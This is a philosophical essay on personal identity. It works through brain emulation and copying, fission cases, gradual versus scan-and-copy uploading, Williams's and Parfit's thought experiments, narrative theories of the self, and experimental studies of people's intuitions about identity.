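An experiment on flies could test whether memories can be read from a preserved brain. Researchers could train ten flies to avoid one smell and ten to avoid another, then preserve and map their brains. A second team, knowing only the two smells, would try to work out from the maps what each fly had learned. If they tossed a coin for each fly instead, their chance of getting all twenty right would be about one in a million.

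If the second team succeeded using wiring alone, the pessimists in the survey would have to raise their estimates considerably. If it also needed chemical labels on the synapses, a human scan would have to record those too. If the team could identify the smells only with recordings from living flies, a preserved human brain would probably be missing much of what an emulation needs.

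## If someone is copied, which one is the original?

Anyone who could run one emulation of a brain could run two, or run one while the person it came from was still alive. Suppose a clinic scans a woman called Ruth on Monday and sends her home. On Tuesday it uses the scan to start a copy of her in a new body built to match the old one. On Wednesday it destroys the body that went home. On Thursday the copy, who has Ruth's memories up to the scan, goes to dinner at Ruth's sister's house. Is the sister having dinner with Ruth?

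If a person continues wherever her psychology continues, and a scan can carry that psychology, then the copy seems to be Ruth. But the woman who woke up in Ruth's bed on Tuesday, in a different part of town from the copy, had Ruth's psychology too.

### Lefty and Righty

Philosophers call this problem fission, and they usually discuss it through an imaginary operation based on a real one. In a hemispherectomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by removing or disconnecting one half of the patient's cerebrum, sometimes the left half, which normally controls speech. Doctors and families still regard the patient as the same person afterwards, so half a cerebrum seems to be enough to carry a person's psychology. If you would survive having your whole cerebrum transplanted into another head, you should also survive having one half transplanted and the other destroyed.

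Now suppose surgeons move both halves of your brain, each into a different empty head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two patients Lefty and Righty. Both remember your childhood and intend to keep your dental appointment. If psychological continuity is sufficient for identity, you are both Lefty and Righty, which is a contradiction because they are two different people.

1. Lefty is continuous with you, so you are Lefty.
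2. Righty is continuous with you, so you are Righty.
3. Identity is symmetric and transitive, so Lefty is Righty.
4. But Lefty is not Righty. Lefty may die next week while Righty lives to be ninety.

A real hemispherectomy supports only part of this story, because it leaves the patient's lower brain whole and in its own skull, and nobody has ever transplanted half a cerebrum into another head. But the argument requires only that two continuers be possible, and Ruth's clinic would produce two without surgery.

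*Fission and Personal Identity Over Time* (Merricks, 1997) quotes a passage in which Parfit lists what might happen to him if the two halves of his brain were transplanted into different bodies. He might not survive, he might survive as one of the two people, or he might survive as both, with two bodies and a divided mind. The first answer is unattractive because he would have survived if only one half had been transplanted, the second because there is no reason to pick one person over the other, and the third because two people who can play tennis against each other are hard to count as one.

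Parfit did think that one person could briefly have a divided mind. Uzquiano, in *What Matters in Survival*, describes operations in which surgeons cut the fibres between the hemispheres of a few people with severe epilepsy, to confine the causes of their fits. Parfit imagined being able to disconnect and reconnect his hemispheres at will. In a maths exam he divides his mind, tries a different method with each half, and then reunites them to write down the answer. He says it is natural to call him one person throughout, because there is only one body and the mind soon comes back together. Neither reason applies to Lefty and Righty, who have separate bodies and whose minds do not reunite.

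### Adding a condition

The most common reply, the non-branching view, is that a later person is you only if she is continuous with you and nobody else is. On this view, neither Lefty nor Righty is you, and you stopped existing when the surgeons divided your cerebrum. You would have lived if they had destroyed one of the halves.

On this view, Ruth stops existing on Tuesday because somebody across town has switched on a machine, even though nothing has happened to her body or her train of thought. If the clinic had destroyed her body immediately after the scan instead of letting her go home, there would have been only one continuer, and Ruth would have survived as the copy, provided that scanning is an acceptable cause.

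The condition also needs careful wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version requires that no other being is *then* continuous with you. On Tuesday there are two such beings, so the copy isn't Ruth. By Thursday the copy is the only one left, so she is Ruth. But the woman at dinner on Thursday is the woman who woke up in the clinic on Tuesday, and she can't both be Ruth and not be Ruth. To avoid this contradiction, the condition has to require that nobody else ever branched off from you. But then, if somebody secretly ran a copy of you for a minute some years ago and deleted it, you died when they ran it.

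The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a less drastic condition in 1981. On his closest-continuer theory, a later person is you if she continues you closely enough and nobody else continues you as closely. *What am I?*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, points out that materialists and psychological theorists can both use this strategy. Lefty and Righty tie, so neither is you, but someone who continues you less closely doesn't threaten your survival. On Tuesday the woman at home has Ruth's original brain and, unlike the copy, remembers Monday evening. She is the closest continuer, so she is Ruth, as most people would expect.

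Nozick's theory has more trouble with Wednesday, when the first body is gone and the copy is the closest continuer left. If we compare continuers afresh at each moment, the copy becomes Ruth after a day of being somebody else, which is the same contradiction as before. If we compare their whole futures, a copy who lives for forty years might be a closer continuer than a body that lasted two days, and then the woman at breakfast on Tuesday wasn't Ruth. Nozick could avoid both results by adding a rule that a continuer who loses the comparison once can never win it later. But then Ruth dies on Wednesday, even though the copy is a good enough continuer to have been her if the clinic had acted two days earlier.

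### Two people from the start

David Lewis, another American philosopher, accepted that Lefty and Righty are two people and that each is continuous with the patient before the operation, but he denied that there was only one patient. On his view, a person is spread out in time, with earlier and later parts, as a road is spread out in space. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork, and someone standing there sees only one. In the same way, Lefty and Righty shared a body and every thought until the surgeons separated them.

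So two women lay in the scanner on Monday. One lived until Wednesday, and the other is still alive. Nobody died on Tuesday, and identity remains transitive, because the two women overlap without being identical.

A drawback of Lewis's view is that the number of people in the scanner depends on what happens the next day. If a power cut had stopped the clinic from starting the copy, there would have been only one. Lewis softens this by saying that we ordinarily count people who share their present part as one person, so the receptionist was right to count one patient.

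Parfit raised a different problem, about what the two people want. On Monday night Ruth hopes to be alive on Friday. On Lewis's view, two women share this hope, and it will come true for only one of them. Lewis answered that the hope they share must be plural, that at least one of *us* will be alive. That hope comes true, but it is a poor substitute for what the shorter-lived woman would have hoped if she could think separately, which is that she herself would be alive.

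### Letting people branch

Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity holds that a person continues as long as her psychological structure does, so if it continues in two places, she does too. Other theories try to avoid this result. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) recommend Cerullo's theory and describe the branches as descendants "of equal primacy". Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, published a defence of it for cases where the first body survives. Critics usually assume that the person's stream of consciousness stays in the old brain while a new one starts in the copy. Defenders of branching say instead that one stream has split.

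On Tuesday, then, both women are Ruth, and on Wednesday one branch of her ends. But if "are" means numerical identity, the argument about Lefty and Righty still applies. The word "descendants" suggests a way to avoid it. Two cousins can both descend from one grandmother without being the same person, because descent isn't identity. If branching is like descent, the theory is coherent, but it is no longer an account of which woman is numerically the same as the woman who was scanned. Under it, both women stand in some other relation to her, and that relation is good enough.

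Others use the distinction between types and tokens. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* applies it to legal and moral responsibility. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case there could be as many instances of a person as there are copies of a book. He adds that this conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity, which assume that a mind is a concrete thing. If Ruth is like a novel, the clinic destroyed only one copy of her on Wednesday. But that copy was a woman with plans for the evening and two days of memories that the other copy lacks.

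### The organism and the soul

An animalist needs no special condition to handle Ruth's case. Scanning an organism doesn't move it, so Ruth is the organism that went home on Monday, and she died on Wednesday. The woman at dinner is two days old and falsely remembers having a childhood. This is true no matter what order the clinic does things in or how many copies it makes. In the surgical case, you are the animal left behind with an empty head, and neither Lefty nor Righty is you.

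That is an advantage over the conditions about rivals. Animalism still has its usual drawback, which is that it implies a patient with your memories and half of your brain is not you. Animalists also have to explain some cases of fission. A flatworm cut in half can grow into two flatworms, and an early human embryo can split into twins. An animalist will probably say that the original stops existing in such cases, but then has to answer the objection that it would have survived if only one half had lived. Ordinary human adults don't divide in this way, though, and scanning doesn't make them divide.

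Another view is that one of the two patients is you even though nothing about their bodies or minds makes it so. Merricks has defended a version of this, anticriterialism, on which physical and psychological continuity are evidence of identity but don't always guarantee it. Dualists can say that your soul went with Lefty, not Righty. According to the Notre Dame notes, dualism seems immune to the problem of fission, and some dualists have counted this in its favour. But Lefty and Righty would each claim to have your soul, and no test could show that either of them was wrong.

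### One neuron at a time

Many people who would refuse the clinic's offer might accept a slower procedure. As in Chalmers's thought experiment with silicon chips, surgeons replace Ruth's neurons one by one, and after some months her brain is entirely artificial. She never lies unconscious while somebody reads out a file, and there is never a second Ruth. Chalmers calls gradual uploading "certainly the safest method".

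Wiley and Koene argue that this preference is a mistake. They compare gradual replacement with destructive scan-and-copy, in which technicians preserve, slice and scan the brain, then build a new one from the data. To make the comparison fair, they assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, "down to the last atom". They then connect the two through a third procedure, instantaneous replacement, in which artificial neurons move into place beside all the natural ones and take over at the same moment when someone flips a switch.

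The first step compares scan-and-copy with instantaneous replacement. The obvious difference is distance, since one new brain is across the room and the other is in the patient's head. But an artificial neuron can't occupy the same spot as the natural one, so even replacement in the head moves each neuron's function by roughly 10 to 100 microns. For 86 billion neurons, shifts of 10 microns add up to 860 kilometres. If distance matters to survival, there must be either a sharp cut-off, where a person survives one move but would die if it were slightly longer, or a range of distances at which the result is partly the old person and partly somebody new. Wiley and Koene find both absurd and conclude that distance is irrelevant.

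Wiley and Koene's second step applies the same argument to speed. Replacing a whole brain in 100 days requires replacing about 10,000 neurons a second, and doing it in a day requires about a million a second. If the patient survived gradual replacement but not instantaneous replacement, she would have to stop surviving at some speed in between, although the finished brain would be the same at every speed. Wiley and Koene again reject both a cut-off and a blend, and conclude that gradual replacement is equivalent to instantaneous replacement, which is equivalent to scan-and-copy. A person therefore survives either all of them or none, and they think she survives all of them.

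A critic might compare this to arguing that one grain of sand is a heap because removing a single grain never turns a heap into something else. Their answer is that everybody agrees a heap differs from a grain, whereas the dispute here is whether the two ends of the range differ at all. That is fair, but it means the range can't settle the dispute. The argument depends on the assumption that if two procedures produce the same physical object, how it was produced can't affect who it is, at least until somebody proves otherwise. They defend this assumption by appealing to parsimony. A link between identity and speed would leave no physical trace in the finished brain, so they think we should do without it.

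The assumption is false of many other things. Two banknotes can be physically identical even though one came from the mint and the other from a forger. Weber points out in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that it fails for people too, since a perfect duplicate of your future self wouldn't be you if it had no causal connection with you. Wiley and Koene could accept this and reply that both of their procedures do have a causal connection with the patient. The question would then be which causal connections are good enough, and the fact that the finished brains are the same doesn't help answer it.

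Weber thinks the missing element is immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its later ones. A statue is here today because it was here yesterday. If we gathered the dust of a lost Michelangelo and arranged every grain as before, we would have made a replica, because we, not the statue's earlier states, would have caused the arrangement. Weber also thinks that a car that gets new parts over the years is still the same car, but that if mechanics throw away all its parts overnight and build the same model from new ones, the result is a different car.

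To connect this with speed, he imagines an object made of 100 parts, in which a replacement part counts as established after three units of time. If *r* parts are replaced per unit of time, then once the process is under way, 3*r* parts are newcomers at any moment and established parts do (100 − 3*r*) per cent of the work. That share is 97 per cent when *r* is 1, 85 per cent when *r* is 5, and 70 per cent when *r* is 10. In instantaneous replacement it is zero, because newcomers do all the work from the start. Gradual replacement therefore slowly changes the material of one brain, while in the other two procedures one brain ends and another begins. If a person lasts only as long as her brain does, she survives only gradual replacement.

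This is a good answer to the charge that a preference for slow replacement is irrational, and Weber claims little more for it than that. It leaves much unsettled about the number three in his model. If an artificial neuron becomes an established part of the brain only after a month of work, replacing a brain in 100 days is rather fast. If it needs only a few milliseconds, surgeons could safely replace the whole brain in a morning. Weber also accepts that at some borderline speeds it will be indeterminate whether the patient survives. He doesn't think this counts against his view, because cars and trees have borderline cases too. He suggests that indeterminate survival seems impossible to us because we imagine our own future from the inside, and nobody can imagine a borderline case of having an experience.

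### What the two women could find out

Imagining things from the inside does not help much with copying either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a duplicating machine with two boxes that look alike. You step into the "in" box and briefly lose consciousness while the machine records your complete physical state. It then builds a perfect duplicate of you in the "out" box. The two people who wake up both remember stepping into the "in" box, and both think they are you. Even if one is right, she has no better reason for her belief than the other has. The technicians know who came out of which box, but they have sworn to keep it secret.

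Ruth's two continuers are slightly better off, because there was a day between the scan and the copy. A woman who remembers going home on Monday evening can work out that she isn't the copy. If the clinic had hidden the date and woken them both in the same sort of room straight after the scan, neither could have told which she was. A good copy has the same sincere conviction and accurate memories as the original, so only outside records, such as the clinic's log or footage from a camera in the corridor, can distinguish them.

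Before you step into the machine, it is also unclear what you should expect to see when you wake up. A full description of the machine predicts with certainty that somebody will wake up in each box, but it doesn't give the chance that you will find yourself in one or the other, even as fifty-fifty. Sienicki, in the 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Idealism I*, draws on work by Jones and Müller to suggest that duplication may leave ordinary physics without a unique rule for what you should expect to experience. An animalist would say that you should be certain of waking in the "in" box, but on waking she still wouldn't know which box she was in.

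### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit used fission to argue that finding the original matters less than it seems. He starts with the single transplant, in which surgeons destroy one half of your cerebrum and move the other.

1. Your relation to the one surviving patient contains everything that matters in survival.
2. When surgeons move both halves, your relation to Lefty is the same in itself. The only difference is that Righty exists down the corridor.
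3. Somebody down the corridor can't take away what matters in your relation to Lefty.
4. So your relation to Lefty contains everything that matters, and so does your relation to Righty.
5. But you are neither Lefty nor Righty.

It follows that you can have everything that matters in survival without surviving. Parfit thinks we have reason to want psychological continuity and connectedness, and that the last condition in his criterion of identity, that no one else is also continuous with you, adds little or nothing. Before the operation, you would have no good reason to bribe the surgeon to destroy the second half of your brain, even if the non-branching view is correct and destroying it would save your life.

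On Wednesday morning the woman at home is in a harder position than the patient before the operation, because the copy doesn't share her last two days. Parfit compares a case like hers to taking a kind of sleeping pill after which people stay awake for a while but later forget that time. People who take these pills don't think of it as a kind of death. Ruth would lose two days instead of half an hour. Parfit concluded that dying while a replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival, though he knew that few people could feel this.

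Lewis would reject step 5 because he thinks there are two people before the operation, each of whom goes on to be one of the patients afterwards. Mark Johnston resists the argument for a different reason. He agrees that it would be reasonable to care about Lefty and Righty much as you care about yourself. But he thinks this is a sensible extension of our ordinary concern to a strange case, much as race organisers might give two winners' medals after a tie, and that nothing follows about whether identity matters in ordinary cases.

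Parfit also argued that if a person's continued existence just consists in certain facts about brains and mental states, then only those facts can matter. Johnston replied that by this reasoning nothing would matter, because everything we care about, including pain, may consist in the movements of particles, and no movement of a particle matters in itself.

Merricks (2022) defends the importance of identity by connecting survival with anticipation, which means looking forward to an experience as one we will have ourselves. An imagined sales pitch in Knight's *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) shows why this is appealing. A travel agent will send you to Tahiti for $10,000. For $6,000 he will put you under anaesthetic and send an exact copy of you instead, and for $2,000 he will send a fairly good copy. Knight, who argues that conscious states can't be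 copied at all, expects every customer to ask, "What will I experience?" If the answer is a week of anaesthetic, the customer has little reason to choose a cheaper offer.

Anticipation is hard to apply to fission itself, though. Suppose Lefty will wake up to the smell of coffee and Righty to the sound of rain. If you may anticipate only what you yourself will experience, and you are neither patient, you should anticipate nothing, as if you were about to die. Yet if the surgeons were going to destroy Righty's half, you could look forward to the coffee. It is hard to believe that saving Righty's half makes your prospects so much worse. Parfit's argument is therefore strong where people really do divide, but Johnston is right that it gives us much less reason to stop caring about identity in a world where nobody has divided yet.

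### What philosophers and other people believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey answered by 1,785 philosophers. On personal identity, about 44 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19 per cent a biological view and 15 per cent a further-fact view, on which identity is something over and above bodies and psychology. The rest were undecided or gave other answers.

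Another question was about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter. About 40 per cent thought the traveller dies and 35 per cent thought she survives. For replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54 per cent chose death and just over a quarter chose survival. Support for survival is lower in both cases than support for psychological views, so a good number of psychological theorists apparently don't think copying is the right kind of cause to keep a person in existence. Some of them may also doubt that a digital emulation would be conscious.

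Philosophers of all schools have mostly assumed that one person can't be in two places at once. Weaver and Turri (2018), in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, tested whether other people assume it too. In their first experiment, 100 Americans read about a man called Derek who steps into a teletransporter on Earth. In one version, a figure steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife. In the other, a second figure also steps out on Mars and hugs Derek's mother. Of the people who read about two figures, 70 per cent chose "Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother" as the best description. When asked where Derek was at the end, 56 per cent ticked both planets.

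The researchers then changed the story to rule out other explanations. In a version where doctors put each half of Derek's brain into a new body, 73 per cent said that he had hugged both women, and 51 per cent placed him in both recovery rooms. Participants might have been reluctant to deprive a mother of her son, so in another version Derek fetched a shirt from Venus and trousers from Mars, or an infant daughter and an infant son. Overall, 78 per cent said he had fetched both. The figure was 80 per cent when the two men stayed apart for a second, an hour or a week, and the length of time made no significant difference. It was 77 per cent when each man gained five pounds, or when one gained five pounds and the other lost five. It was 70 per cent in a much shorter story that gave the exact time of each event.

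The results are consistent, but the stories about clothes and children all end with a single man back on Earth, holding both things. This is partly why Parfit was willing to speak of one person in the maths exam. In the two experiments where the figures stay apart, only about half of the participants put Derek in both places. The man on Earth also disappears in all the teletransporter stories, so nobody had to choose between a copy and an original who was still on Earth.

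In *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, De Freitas and Rips (2024) doubt that people really think of one person as two. They asked participants to imagine being duplicated. Most did not identify with both people when there was any reason to favour one. Participants were more likely to identify with the copy if the original had been killed, or if they had imagined the scene through the copy's eyes. Even when the original body vanished and two equal copies appeared, fewer people said that both were the original once they had to consider practical consequences, such as whether both could share a bedroom with the original's spouse. Participants also said they couldn't imagine both points of view at once.

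People seem to pick the best available candidate, much as Nozick's theory recommends, and to change their minds when a better one appears. In one experiment, De Freitas and Rips tested whether people who had switched to the copy when the original died would switch back when the original came back to life. Picking the best candidate is quite a sensible way to decide whom to treat as yourself, but it can't be right as a belief about numerical identity, because the copy was the same individual throughout and can't have been you only while the original was dead.

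## How much can a person change and still be the same person?

Copying a person produces two candidates for being the same person. If a man asks to become a tiger, there is only one candidate, but so little of him may remain that it is unclear whether he still exists. If a machine changes him in small steps, it is also hard to say at which step he would stop being the same person. Philosophers have used such series of small changes to argue against both bodily and psychological theories of identity.

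### One operation, described twice

The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, described a single operation in two ways and found that he drew opposite conclusions from them. (He is not the Williams who wrote the novel.)

In the first description, two people, A and B, enter a machine that swaps the information in their brains, so that the person with A's body has B's memories and character, and the person with B's body has A's. Before the swap, the experimenter says he will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other, and he asks A and B to choose on selfish grounds. A wants the money to go to the person with B's body, and B wants it to go to the person with A's body. Without telling them his decision, the experimenter does what B asked. The person with B's body then complains about the pain and says he had chosen the opposite. The person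 with A's body is pleased with the money and with his good judgement. It looks as though A and B have swapped bodies, and as though each was right to care about the body that would get his memories.

Other details support the same conclusion. Suppose A went into the machine hoping to escape his anxiety, and B went in hoping to escape some terrible memories. The person with B's body will report that he is just as anxious as before, and the person with A's body will report that he still has the memories.

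In the second description, a man who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that by then you will have forgotten his warning, which is no comfort, because torture hurts just as much when you aren't expecting it. Next he says that you will have forgotten your whole life, then that you will have false memories instead, and finally that these will fit another person's life, because he will copy them from that person's brain. None of this seems a reason to stop being afraid. You could go mad, believe you were George IV and still be in agony. Yet this is also a description of A's side of the body swap.

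Bernard Williams thinks people would fear torture even if they knew their character and beliefs would change first, because pain hardly depends on either. Someone terrified of heights has less reason to dread a mountaintop if he will have lost his phobia before he gets there, but a change in character or belief gives him no reason to expect that torture won't hurt.

One objection is that the second description leaves out the person with B's body, and that this person will be you. Bernard Williams answers with a series of six operations, each ending with the experimenter torturing the person who has A's body.

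1. The experimenter gives A total amnesia.
2. He also changes A's character.
3. He changes A's character and adds memories that fit nobody's life.
4. The new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. He gets them by copying B's brain, which leaves B as he was.
6. He does the same, and also puts A's character and memories into B.

A clearly has reason to fear the pain in the first case. It is hard to see why he should stop fearing it when his false memories are modeled on B's, or when they are copied from B. The sixth case differs from the fifth only in what happens to B, so if the person with A's body is not A in the sixth case, he isn't A in the fifth either. A would then have to have stopped existing somewhere between losing his memory and acquiring a copy of B's, yet no step looks big enough to have ended his existence.

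Parfit strengthens the point by moving the change to the middle of the torture. If you lost your memories while in agony, it is hard to believe that you would stop existing and somebody else would feel the rest of the pain.

Bernard Williams tentatively concluded that A, if choosing selfishly, should pass the pain to the person with B's body, though he said this would be risky. He distrusted the first description because it was so tidy. If the experimenter had stopped at the fifth case, or made two people with A's memories, nobody would have talked so readily of a swap. He also noticed that the two descriptions lead us to think of ourselves as bodies when we imagine our own future and of others as minds, the reverse of what we might expect. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, points out that philosophers have argued ever since about what follows from this.

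### From you to Greta Garbo

Parfit thought the argument proved too much, because a similar one works against theories based on the body. He first turned Bernard Williams's case into a range of operations called the Psychological Spectrum. A surgeon has many switches, each of which replaces a few of your memories with Napoleon's and makes your character slightly more like his. Flipping one switch wouldn't kill you, and it seems that flipping one more never would either. So you would apparently survive even if the surgeon flipped them all and none of your psychology remained.

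In the Physical Spectrum, scientists leave your psychology alone and replace some percentage of your cells with exact duplicates. You surely survive if they replace 1 per cent, but replacing 100 per cent means destroying your body and building a replica. If survival depends on your original cells, there must be some percentage in between above which you would not survive. No experiment could find it, since the patient would wake up at every percentage believing he was you. Most people find it easier to accept that you would survive at every percentage, which would mean you don't need your original body.

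The Combined Spectrum is meant to show that we can't accept both results by saying that either kind of continuity is enough. The scientists now replace your cells with *different* ones, modelled on those of the film star Greta Garbo at 30. After the smallest operation, you have lost a few memories, gained a few of hers and started to enjoy acting, and your eyes look slightly more like hers. After a bigger one, most of your body and mind match hers. At the far end, the scientists destroy you and build a replica of Garbo from new matter. This time we can't say that you survive throughout, because the woman at the far end has no connection with you.

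Then either there is a sharp line somewhere in the range, so that replacing a handful of extra cells makes the difference between your living and dying, or there are cases in the middle where the question of whether you survive has no answer. Parfit finds the second much easier to believe.

### Losing ten per cent a year

Ordinary life also replaces people's memories, desires and habits, only more slowly. Parfit's threshold for strong connectedness is half the usual number of connections from one day to the next. Applying it to years instead of days makes the effect of slow change easy to calculate. If a share *r* of a person's connections survives each year, a share *r*ⁿ of the original connections is left after *n* years. With *r* at 90 per cent, the results are as follows:

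| Years | Original connections left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 6 | 53% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 12 | 28% |
| 20 | 12% |

Every yearly link is strong, but after seven years fewer than half of the original connections are left. If strong connectedness were identity, the man at 30 would be the same person as the man at 36, and the man at 36 the same person as the man at 42, but the man at 42 would not be the same person as the man at 30. A better memory only delays the problem. If 95 per cent of connections last each year, the share left falls below half after 14 years, and if 99 per cent last, after 69.

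The calculation assumes that every connection is equally likely to disappear, which is false. A man may keep his accent and his fear of dogs all his life but forget nearly every lunch he has eaten. If 30 per cent of his connections were permanent and he lost a tenth of the rest each year, he would fall below half after 12 years instead of seven. If more than half were permanent, he would never fall below half. So a theory based on connectedness could describe a normal human lifetime without contradiction, but only if enough of a person's connections happen to be permanent.

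Continuity avoids the contradiction because it needs only an unbroken chain of strong links, but it sets no limit on the total change. If scientists carried out the Garbo operation gradually, replacing one-hundredth of your original features each month, you would always be 99 per cent connected to the person you were a month before. After eight years and four months, you would have no distinctive connection with the person you started as. If any reliable cause will do, the Garbo-like woman at the end is you, even though she clearly wouldn't be if the scientists had done it all in one afternoon.

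A defender of continuity can accept this, since many things can gradually become what they couldn't become suddenly. He could also adopt Parfit's narrow version, which requires normal causes and doesn't count radical, unwanted changes made by tampering with the brain. But that wouldn't help with someone who became just as different through several centuries of ordinary living.

Parfit imagines people whose bodies last for ever and whose distinctive psychological connections fade over about 500 years. Continuity makes each of them a single immortal person. But when one of them says "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas", her friends can't assume that she remembers the mountains or has anything in common with the woman who climbed them. Parfit suggests that these people might use "I" only for the part of their lives to which they are now strongly connected, and attribute the rest to "an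 earlier self". Caroline, nearly six hundred years after the Change, might need to talk like this. If she lost 10 per cent of her remaining connections each year, the expected share left from her old life would be about one in 10²⁷.

Parfit denies that continuity is all we should care about. Most people would hate to learn that in two days they would remember nothing from before tomorrow, even though their memories would still form an overlapping chain. They would also hate to stop loving everyone they now love, however smoothly it happened. But if hypnosis rid someone of his laziness, his untidiness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all memory of a wretched past, he would probably be delighted, even though he would be less connected to his old self. So we can't measure how good or bad a change is for him by counting connections, because he also cares which ones he loses.

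### Can survival have no answer?

Parfit thinks that in the middle of the Combined Spectrum, "Will it be me?" is an empty question, like the one about the revived club. He compares it to the puzzle about heaps. Most people don't believe in a hidden fact about whether eight grains of sand make a heap, and we can decide that a heap starts at ten. In the same way, if you knew exactly which of your cells and memories the scientists would replace, you would know everything that was going to happen.

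Bernard Williams had already objected that this kind of answer may satisfy onlookers but is no use to A, who wants to know whether to be afraid. If you know that you or one of four other people will be hurt, you can be partly afraid and partly hopeful, because it will turn out to be you or it won't. In the borderline case, neither will ever turn out to be true. If you imagine the pain as yours, you have assumed that you will be the one who feels it, and if you refuse to, you have assumed that you won't. You can't expect half a pain either, since the person who wakes up will feel it fully.

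This shows that we can't picture an indeterminate future from the inside, but such a future may still be possible. Weber made a similar argument about gradual replacement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that explains the indeterminacy. If people have parts spread out in time, as Lewis thought, then many overlapping things are now thinking your thoughts. One lasts as long as your psychological continuity does, another only as long as your psychological connectedness, and another as long as your organism. The word "I" probably doesn't refer to just one of them, so there may be no fact about which one you are. On this theory A's fear has some basis, because some of the things now thinking his thoughts will be in pain tomorrow and others will have ended.

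Another option is to draw a line by convention, as lawyers do when deciding who owns something that has changed beyond recognition. Bernard Williams thinks this makes no sense as advice to A, the person facing the operations, because A's reasons for fear can't depend on what somebody else decides to call him. Parfit agrees that such a line wouldn't matter. If two neighbouring operations differ by a few cells, it would be irrational to regard one as ordinary survival and the other as death merely because we had drawn the line between them.

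People who believe in a sharp line that nobody drew have a harder time explaining it. One explanation would be a soul that carried our psychology. Replacing brain cells would then make little difference until the soul left, when the patient's whole personality would change at once, so surgeons could find the line. Parfit thinks the evidence is against this, because brain damage can remove part of someone's psychology and leave the rest. Without a soul, a believer in the sharp line has to say that it separates life from death even though nothing important happens there. Some philosophers think that every vague word, including "heap", has a sharp boundary we can't know. They may be right, but such a boundary wouldn't give A much reason to care which side of it he was on.

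### Life stories and self-models

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), the American philosopher Marya Schechtman argued that philosophers had concentrated on whether a person at one time is the same as a person at another, when much of what people care about depends on which actions, experiences and traits are truly someone's own. In her view, a person makes them her own by understanding her life as an unfolding story. She doesn't have to write it down, but she has to be able to explain roughly why she did what she did, and the story has to fit the basic facts. A man who sincerely tells Napoleon's life story as his own doesn't make Napoleon's actions his, because the story doesn't fit the facts of his life.

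Goertzel proposes that a mind is one self if it changes slowly enough that at each stage it understands where it came from, where it is and where it is going as parts of one self. He calls this solution "obviously controversial".

Both ideas seem to suit people who deliberately change themselves. Suppose a timid accountant asks Prime Intellect to make him a little braver. The braver man finds accountancy dull and asks for musical talent, and the musician later asks to enjoy solitude. After forty changes, he shares almost nothing with the accountant. But he remembers each request and can say why he made it, so he passes both tests.

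If he makes all forty changes overnight, the tests may give different answers. He can still tell a true and coherent story in which he was unhappy and chose a new character. Schechtman can allow that, although she might doubt whether the musician could feel that the accountant's life was his. Goertzel would probably consider the change too fast.

The tests also give different answers if the man asks for each year's changes to include losing every memory more than ten years old. At every stage he regards his recent past and near future as parts of one life, so on a natural reading of Goertzel's criterion he remains one self, however much he changes. On Schechtman's view, the accountant gradually stops being part of his story. That seems closer to how most people would feel, but it would be strange to conclude that the accountant had died, on no particular day, because the man no longer remembered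 being him.

Neither test adequately explains persistence by itself. A machine could give somebody a strong sense of having always been one self, and we would still want to know whether it was true. Schechtman's requirement that the story fit the facts helps, but if the fact is "I was that accountant", the story can't be what makes it true. Butler raised the same difficulty about memory. Some people, including the philosopher Galen Strawson by his own account, don't see their lives as stories at all, yet they presumably persist as other people do. The tests are better suited to a different question, whether the musician can regard the accountant's choices as his own.

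### What people judge when character changes

Psychologists and philosophers have tested how people outside philosophy think about such changes. In *Intuitions about Personal Identity* (2010), Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno gave participants a case much like Bernard Williams's second description. A man needs brain surgery that will save his life but permanently destroy his memories and everything else distinctive about his mind, and afterwards he will have painful injections. Most participants said that he would feel the pain. But when the researchers asked in general terms what it takes for a future person to be you, people tended to mention memory and other psychological features, and they largely kept this view after considering a case that suggested otherwise.

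The question about pain is the better evidence about persistence because it avoids the ambiguous phrase "the same person". It is still imperfect, because calling the patient by his old name after the operation suggests that he is still there, just as the torturer in the original case does by continuing to say "you".

*The Essential Moral Self* (2014), by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, reports five studies of which psychological changes most affect whether people see someone as the same person. One was about a man who has part of his brain replaced after an accident. Participants thought he was less like the same person if he lost his conscience than if he lost his memories or his ability to recognise objects.

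In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), the same two researchers surveyed 248 people who had a relative with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages social and moral behaviour early on; Alzheimer's disease, which usually begins with memory loss; or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change in who the patient seemed to be. Change in moral character was the strongest predictor of these answers, and memory loss had no measurable effect, which is evidence against the view that Locke's memory criterion is common sense.

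But the families were probably not judging whether the patient still existed. They answered survey questions about, for example, whether the patient seemed like a stranger or was still the same person underneath. A daughter can say that her father has become a stranger and still make his lunch because he is her father.

Kevin Tobia's *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015) gives another reason to doubt that such answers are about persistence. Gage was an American railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his head in 1848. His friends said he was "no longer Gage". Some of Tobia's participants read about a kind Phineas who became cruel after the accident, and others read about a cruel Phineas who became kind. Participants were more willing to say that he was not the same man when he had changed for the worse. The two changes were equally large, and it is hard to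 see how a man's continued existence could depend on whether he changed for better or worse. People may believe that everyone is good deep down, and so see the kind Phineas as the real one.

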